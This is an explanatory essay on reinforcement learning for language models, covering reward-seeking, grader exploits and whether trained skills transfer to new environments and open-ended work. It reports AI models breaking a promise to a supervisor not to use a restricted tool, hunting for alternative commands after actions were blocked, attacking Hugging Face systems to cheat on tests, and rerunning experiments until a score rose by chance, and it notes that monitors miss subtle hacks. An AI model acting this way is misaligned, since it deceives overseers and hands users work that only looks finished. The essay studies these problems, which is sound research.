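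In a test of honesty, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then finds that it needs the tool to finish the task. A late version of o3 broke the promise 87% of the time after reading documents that described a grader that rewards finishing the task, and 9% of the time after reading documents that described one that rewards honesty. An early version broke it 40% and 24% of the time, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 points. The late version's rate was already close to 87% before it read any documents, so most of the change came from the belief that graders reward honesty.

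As a check, Højmark and colleagues measured a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to hack. Its average gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. The gap changed far less for a second such model, which was a weaker hacker.

It isn't clear how common the effect is. The rise during training was observed in a single series of models, was stronger on some evaluations than on others, and is weak evidence about the finished o3, which had safety training. In December 2026, a course participant writing as vigji tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after RL, and did not find the effect (*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*). The difference may be due to the amount or kind of RL, or to the measurement.

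RL can strengthen such a tendency even if no grader scores it. In the earlier example of 64 attempts at a bug, 8 passed. Suppose the model reasoned about the grader in 6 of those 8 passes but in only 14 of the 56 failures. Training on the passes will make that reasoning more common. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) describes this with the Price equation from evolutionary biology, which relates the spread of a trait to its correlation with reproductive success. In RL, the score takes the place of reproductive success. The paper's estimates closely tracked how traits changed in language models trained with GRPO.

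Mechanize's proposal to fix brittle skills with more varied environments may make reward-seeking worse. One million rollouts spread over 10 environments would allow 100,000 attempts in each, plenty for a model to learn tricks specific to that environment. Spread over 10,000 environments, they would allow only 100 attempts in each, but the model could still practise working out what the grader checks in all one million attempts. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, offers a mathematical framework for why traits spread during RL. It predicts that, at fixed compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as reward-seeking.

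*Physics of RL*, an earlier toy model, divides rollouts into those that reason about reward and those that rely on task-specific skills. In the model, reward-seeking can come to dominate as the number of environments grows, even if it starts out very rare, provided that it gives an advantage on average and transfers between environments at least as well as the task-specific skills do. The author calls some of the assumptions unrealistic and proposes experiments to test them.

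Skills used to do the work properly can also apply across many tasks. A commenter on the toy model gives arithmetic as an example, and the careful reading and error-checking that Mechanize hopes to teach are others. Varied training tasks should favour these skills for the same reason they favour reward-seeking. Which gains more will depend partly on the quality of the graders, because that affects how often guessing what they check earns a better score than doing the work properly.

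### What better graders can fix

Mechanize proposes to fix poor graders by spending more on each task, in line with the $2,400 of compute it expected each task to use. Erdil and colleagues see data and compute as complements, so a lab that skimps on one wastes much of what it spends on the other. Reward hacking strengthens their case, because training on a task with an exploitable grader can teach the model to cheat, which is worse than wasting the compute.

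Whether that much money buys a sound grader depends on the task. If an engineer costs $100 an hour, $2,400 pays for three working days. That may be enough to find the main flaws in a small bug-fixing task, but it is very little for software that would take a person months to build. Most of the prices Barber and Denain heard were even lower, though a few especially complex tasks cost $20,000.

According to Rogero, sources generally agree that models hack less when tests and environments are harder to exploit. METR suggests using a monitor to find hacks and then repairing the scoring program. Penalising the model whenever the monitor detects a hack is riskier, because it also rewards hacks too subtle for the monitor to detect.

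A lab has to secure more than the grader. Rogero reports that when Qwen's developers blocked certain actions that could reveal answers, their agents looked for other commands with the same effect. In July 2026, OpenAI models attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and benchmarks, apparently to cheat on tests they had been given.

Even a flawless grader would not remove reward-seeking. It would give full marks both to a model that pursues the task and to one that pursues the marks, so training would not favour one over the other. Another remedy is inoculation prompting, in which developers tell the model during training that hacking is allowed. Anthropic found that this reduced the spread of hacking into other misbehaviour, such as deception and sabotage, though Rogero notes that the method has gaps. It also does not help the model learn the intended skill, because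 a rollout that passes by an exploit contains no practice at writing the encryption tool.

Reward-seeking would not necessarily make Mechanize's forecast wrong. The forecast is about ability, and a model that quickly works out what an unfamiliar grader rewards, and delivers it, has in a sense adapted to a new task. Its benchmark scores would rise as predicted, but users would notice the problem in work that nobody checks closely, where the model could stop at something that only looks finished.

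## Whether skills transfer to new environments and open-ended work

Mechanize's founders and their critics both cite game-playing systems as evidence. The founders think AlphaGo Zero could play only Go because it practised nothing else. Ord, in an October 2025 essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, attributes this narrowness to the training method instead.

### Depth without breadth

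Ord's main example is DeepMind's early work on Atari games. DeepMind hoped that training its system on one game would help it learn others, but the training usually made them harder to learn. The company's superhuman Go player could not have beaten a child at tic-tac-toe. Ord suspects that language models will show a milder version of the same problem, because RL gives them so little information per rollout. Pre-training covered thousands of subjects developers never had in mind, such as fashion advice and Ming dynasty politics, so a better score in one area usually came with gains in areas nobody had tested. RL covers the topics that labs choose, so Ord expects it to produce great depth in those topics and fewer of the surprise abilities that users discovered in GPT-3 and GPT-4.

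Ord presents this as a best guess. The Atari comparison is imperfect because those systems started from scratch, while a language model starts RL with the breadth of its pre-training. The low information content of RL may even help preserve that breadth. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel points out that RL changes a model only as much as success requires, so it overwrites little of what the model already knows. But transferring new skills to other work is harder than retaining old ones.

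In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, an essay addressed to people who expect human-level AI within a few years, Patel (2025) infers from the training environments labs buy that models transfer skills poorly. Labs pay for environments that teach a model to use a web browser or build financial models in Excel, whereas people don't practice using every program they might one day need. Patel argues that this training is pointless if models will soon learn on the job, and that human-level AI is not close if they won't.

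The dilemma leaves out Mechanize's position that enough varied practice may produce a model that learns on the job. Labs could also have a commercial reason to train a skill directly, even if it would eventually transfer from elsewhere. Patel accepts that it makes sense to teach common tools once, but thinks most of a job is specific to one workplace. In his example, a biologist has to decide whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage (a type of immune cell) or only looks like one. An AI researcher replied that it would be easy to train a model to do that. Patel answers that each laboratory prepares slides in its own way, and that nobody would build a separate training pipeline for this judgement and each of the hundred others in a working day.

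Labs could still earn a great deal even if skills transfer little. Patel observes in *The data black hole at the center of AI* that many tasks of accountants and analysts are common enough for labs to train models on them directly and spread the cost over billions of sessions. Rising revenue is therefore poor evidence for Mechanize's forecast, which concerns tasks that models were not trained on.

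### Work that nobody can replay

In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (June 2026), Patel argued that training a skill requires both a grader and a task that a thousand copies of the model can attempt from the same starting point. Labs can do this for coding by copying a repository as often as they like, but Amazon would detect and block bots shopping on its site. Patel thinks this partly explains why models have improved more slowly at using computers than at coding, even though a program can easily check whether an order went through.

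Progress on computer use has been slow only in relative terms. On OSWorld, a test of computer use on which people score about 72%, the best model scored 12% in April 2024, and Anthropic reported 61% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, though the test changed somewhat in between. Patel himself expects fast progress once models can build faithful clones of popular websites and applications. He adds that rebuilding a complex application is excellent coding practice, an argument very close to Mechanize's case for replication training.

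An election, a court case or a business can't be copied and rerun, and its result may take months or years to arrive. A campaign can't repeat the election a thousand times with one speech changed to learn which decision won it. A model that is good at such work must either learn a lot from very little experience or apply skills it learned elsewhere.

According to Patel, optimists answer that a model that has practised millions of tasks in thousands of environments may acquire general skills, such as recovering from errors and making progress on a vague problem for weeks. It could then learn a particular job within one session, without any change to its weights, from the documents, corrections and results in its context window (the text it can take into account at once). If a new employee takes six months to become useful, the window would have to hold six months of experience, and optimists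 expect windows to keep growing.

This is nearly the same as Mechanize's forecast, since GPT-3's few-shot learning also happened inside the prompt. Patel's complaint that a model loses what it learned when the session ends therefore does not contradict the June essay. He also doubts that the skills will extend as far as politics or business, which does challenge the essay, but he has little evidence for it. He cites a remark by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that a model trained on short contexts may get worse when it serves long ones. Patel admits he may be reading too much into this, and says how strongly the skills generalise is an open empirical question.

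### DeepSeek-R1 as an early case

DeepSeek-R1 is useful for studying transfer because DeepSeek published how it trained the model. The paper first describes R1-Zero, an experimental version that DeepSeek trained using RL with GRPO directly after pre-training. DeepSeek used reasoning problems that a program could check, mainly in mathematics and coding. R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 71.0%.

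To make R1 itself, DeepSeek began with a small set of worked examples and then ran RL on reasoning problems. It next fine-tuned the model on about 800,000 samples, which included ordinary writing and question answering, and ran a second round of RL that also rewarded helpfulness and harmlessness. R1 scored 79.8% on AIME, compared with 39.2% for DeepSeek-V3, a chat model built on the same pre-trained base. The gain on SWE-bench Verified, the software engineering test, was smaller, from 42.0% to 49.2%.

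DeepSeek attributed the small gain to having applied little RL to software engineering, because software tests take a long time to run. It also reported that R1 was worse than V3 at function calling, multi-turn conversation, complex role-play and producing output in JSON, a structured data format. But R1 did much better than V3 on tests of open-ended writing and answering, and DeepSeek took this as a sign that the benefits of RL generalise. The later training stages covered writing and general requests directly, which weakens that evidence.

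R1 gained 41 points in competition mathematics but 7 in software engineering, as Ord's hypothesis would predict. Mechanize would also predict this gap for a model that practised so few kinds of task. R1's results can't be used to tell the two explanations apart, because DeepSeek did not train a second version on a wider range of environments.

### Experiments with a handful of environments

Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, measured transfer between five simulated environments. WebShop is an online shop, SearchQA asks questions that require a search engine, TextCraft involves crafting items as in the game Minecraft, ALFWorld simulates household chores, and BabyAI is a simple grid world. The researchers trained small Qwen models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters in one environment at a time and tested them in all five. The 7-billion-parameter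 model changed as follows, in percentage points:

| Trained on | Change there | Average change in the other four |
|---|---|---|
| WebShop | +57.9 | +4.8 |
| SearchQA | +14.9 | +5.9 |
| TextCraft | +47.3 | +6.7 |
| ALFWorld | +65.4 | +3.1 |
| BabyAI | +21.8 | −3.2 |

On average, the model gained about 41 points in the environments where it trained and 3.4 in others, so roughly a twelfth of the improvement carried over. Transfer varied widely between environments. Training on SearchQA raised the WebShop score by 18 points, because the model had learned to search for key details instead of pasting the whole instruction into the search bar. Training on BabyAI cut the WebShop score from 28.6 to 10.3. BabyAI lists the available actions at every step, and Xi and colleagues found that the model came to depend on the list and then struggled to choose valid actions without it. The BabyAI-trained model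 improved slightly in TextCraft and ALFWorld.

The SearchQA result suggests that Mechanize's plan could work in a limited way, without making the model a good learner in general. With thousands of environments, most new tasks might resemble at least one that the model has practised, so it would do well on most tasks and worst on the most unusual work.

Training on several environments also helped. A model that learned WebShop and then TextCraft did slightly better on TextCraft than one trained on TextCraft alone, and it kept nearly all of its WebShop skill. A model trained on a mixture of all five environments did well in all of them, but that left no unfamiliar environment to test it on. When models trained on two environments and the other three were held out, the results depended on which two were used and in what order. Training on BabyAI and then SearchQA gave a TextCraft score almost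 16 points higher than the reverse order.

Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, found more harm than Xi and colleagues did. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on one of four environments, and its success in the others usually fell. In one run, training on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, cut success in WebShop from 34.4% to 15.0%. The model had learned much of its WebShop skill in a short round of RL just beforehand, so the drop partly reflects how easily it forgets recent training.

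Liu and colleagues found that training in environments with more information to read and longer plans to make did less damage to a model's skills in other environments. Realism mattered less, since training on the abstract Sokoban puzzle preserved other skills better than training on a household simulation. When they added irrelevant text to the model's Sokoban observations, its WebShop success after training was 24.8% instead of 15.0%. They tested only four environments and call the pattern indicative, but it gives labs a reason to consider more than how realistic a simulated office is.

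The most direct test of Mechanize's idea would hold the number of tasks fixed and change only their variety. None of these experiments does that, but Sancaktar, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did it on a small scale in *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation*. They trained one copy of an 8-billion-parameter model on 20,000 problems of a single kind, writing a program that turns given inputs into given outputs. They trained another copy on 5,000 of those problems and 5,000 of each of three other kinds: working out a program's input from its output, predicting its output from its input, and finding an input that makes a test fail. The second copy did clearly better on mathematics tests, although the training problems included no mathematics. On new coding problems, it did slightly worse with one attempt and better with ten.

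Adding more problems of the same kind helped much less. Increasing the number of real coding problems from 25,000 to 81,000 brought no proportional gain, which supports the founders' view that a lack of variety limits progress more than a lack of volume. However, all four kinds of problem involve short programs, and mathematics is closely related to programming, so the result provides little evidence about whether coding practice would improve a model's work as a manager.

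The experiments also used only four or five environments, while Mechanize called for thousands and Anthropic now runs thousands. Their models were far smaller than the leading ones, which matters to the analogy with GPT-3 because smaller versions of GPT-3 were much worse at learning from examples in a prompt. The results show that transfer from RL is possible but unreliable at small scale, and they leave open whether it becomes reliable with a thousand environments.

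### Why the same training can help one model and hurt another

Training on varied environments may not be enough if the result also depends on the model's state before RL. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained two models of similar size, Qwen3-14B and Gemma-3-12B, on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one model got better and the other got worse.

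The explanation they propose is that RL mostly changes how often a model uses strategies it already has. They treat each answer as two steps, in which the model first picks a strategy, such as exhaustive search or algebraic simplification, and then carries it out. RL makes the strategies that worked on the training problems more common, and this preference spills over to other problems that the model represents in a similar way. In a simplified version of the theory, after long training and with strategies that always succeed where they apply, the chance of solving a new problem is

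P(after) = P₀(favoured and suitable) / P₀(favoured)

where P₀ is how often the model used those strategies before RL, "favoured" strategies are those that training rewarded most, and "suitable" ones work on the new problem.

Suppose that training favours strategies A and B, and that B and C work on a new problem. One model initially uses A 50% of the time, B 30% and C 20%, so it solves the problem half the time. After RL it uses only A and B, in the same ratio as before, and its success rate falls to 0.3/0.8, or 37.5%. A second model initially uses A 10% of the time, B 40%, C 10%, and an unsuitable strategy D 40%. It also starts with a 50% success rate, but after RL its rate rises to 0.4/0.5, or 80%.

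The theory also helps to settle a dispute about whether RL teaches models anything new. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025), Yue and colleagues found that RL made models more likely to solve a problem at the first attempt, but that the models before RL solved more problems if they had many attempts. Other researchers, in *ProRL* (2025), reported that longer RL expanded the range of problems a model could solve. If p is the chance of success on one attempt, the chance of at least one success in N attempts is

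Pass@N = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

If a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, it will almost always solve it within 1,024 attempts. If RL removes the rare strategy that worked, that chance falls to zero and the model never solves the problem, even if its average first-attempt score rises. But if the chance starts at 0.01%, the model solves the problem within 1,024 attempts only about 10% of the time, and raising the chance to 0.5% makes success almost certain. RL can therefore make a problem solvable or unsolvable within 1,024 attempts just by shifting probability between strategies the model already has.

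Cheng and colleagues found that in mathematics, RL usually improved first-attempt success but reduced the number of problems solved within 1,024 attempts. But on BoxNet, a task that the Qwen model rarely solved before RL, training in mathematics raised first-attempt success from 3.8% to 9.9%, and success within 1,024 attempts from 34% to 51%.

They also compared the Qwen model's solutions to 240 questions before and after RL. The average number of distinct strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, as the theory predicts. About 13% of the answers after RL used a strategy that didn't appear in the 16 answers sampled before RL. Those strategies weren't necessarily new, because 16 samples would have a 72% chance of missing a strategy that the model used 2% of the time. The theory assumes that the set of strategies is fixed from the start, so it can't rule out that RL sometimes creates a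 new one.

For Mechanize, this means another environment helps with a new task only if it rewards strategies the task needs, and may hurt if it rewards others. When Cheng and colleagues added 5,000 coding problems to the Qwen model's training, it got better at coding but did not improve everywhere. Curves fitted to the first part of training predicted performance well in mathematics at nearly twice the compute, but less well in coding and planning, so a lab could not extrapolate transfer as reliably as scores on trained subjects.

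### Research and office work

The labs' current models have trained on far more environments than these experiments used, and researchers have now measured how they do on real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026 the company's agents completed without human help 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). METR also sees improvement in public models. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, add that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

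Success rates at OpenAI ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. Ease of grading doesn't obviously explain the gap, since a program can test whether serving code gives the right output and how fast it runs.

These figures can't show how much RL contributed. Pre-training, algorithms and the software around the models may all have improved between March and October, and researchers may have changed which tasks they gave the models. Outsiders also don't know which tasks the models were trained on. If OpenAI trained its agents to monitor training runs, the 79% is a result of that training and isn't evidence of transfer.

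A test by Epoch AI came closer to work that a model could not have practised. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a training method as good as a recent one that neither had seen. That method, developed by humans, has a model learn from its own earlier mistakes. Each AI had 3,000 GPU-hours for experiments. After an adjustment for slower training, Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, apparently by copying older methods. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance.

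Both models also repeated nearly identical runs until one scored better by chance, and they identified in their reasoning that this would inflate their results. They seem to have carried a habit of chasing scores over to unfamiliar work, although Owen and Bye could not tell how deliberate this was. Two newer models did better but still did not match the human method, even though their training data probably included it, so both finding a good idea and carrying it out were difficult. This evidence comes from a single research problem, and the same article describes recent progress as exceptionally fast.

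AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes two further cases. Agents had six days and thousands of dollars of compute to answer the central questions of two unpublished papers. They did all the engineering without help, but the papers' authors judged the resulting research and rejected it in both cases. Engineering is the part of the job most like the tasks labs can grade automatically, so critics of broad transfer would expect this pattern, though two cases are too few to establish it.

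Results on office work are similar. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the organisation's standard for its employees, including the two with the highest scores on Epoch AI's index of capability tests. The result does not contradict Mechanize's forecast that models would learn unfamiliar tasks quickly, because a test of finished work does not measure how quickly a model learns.
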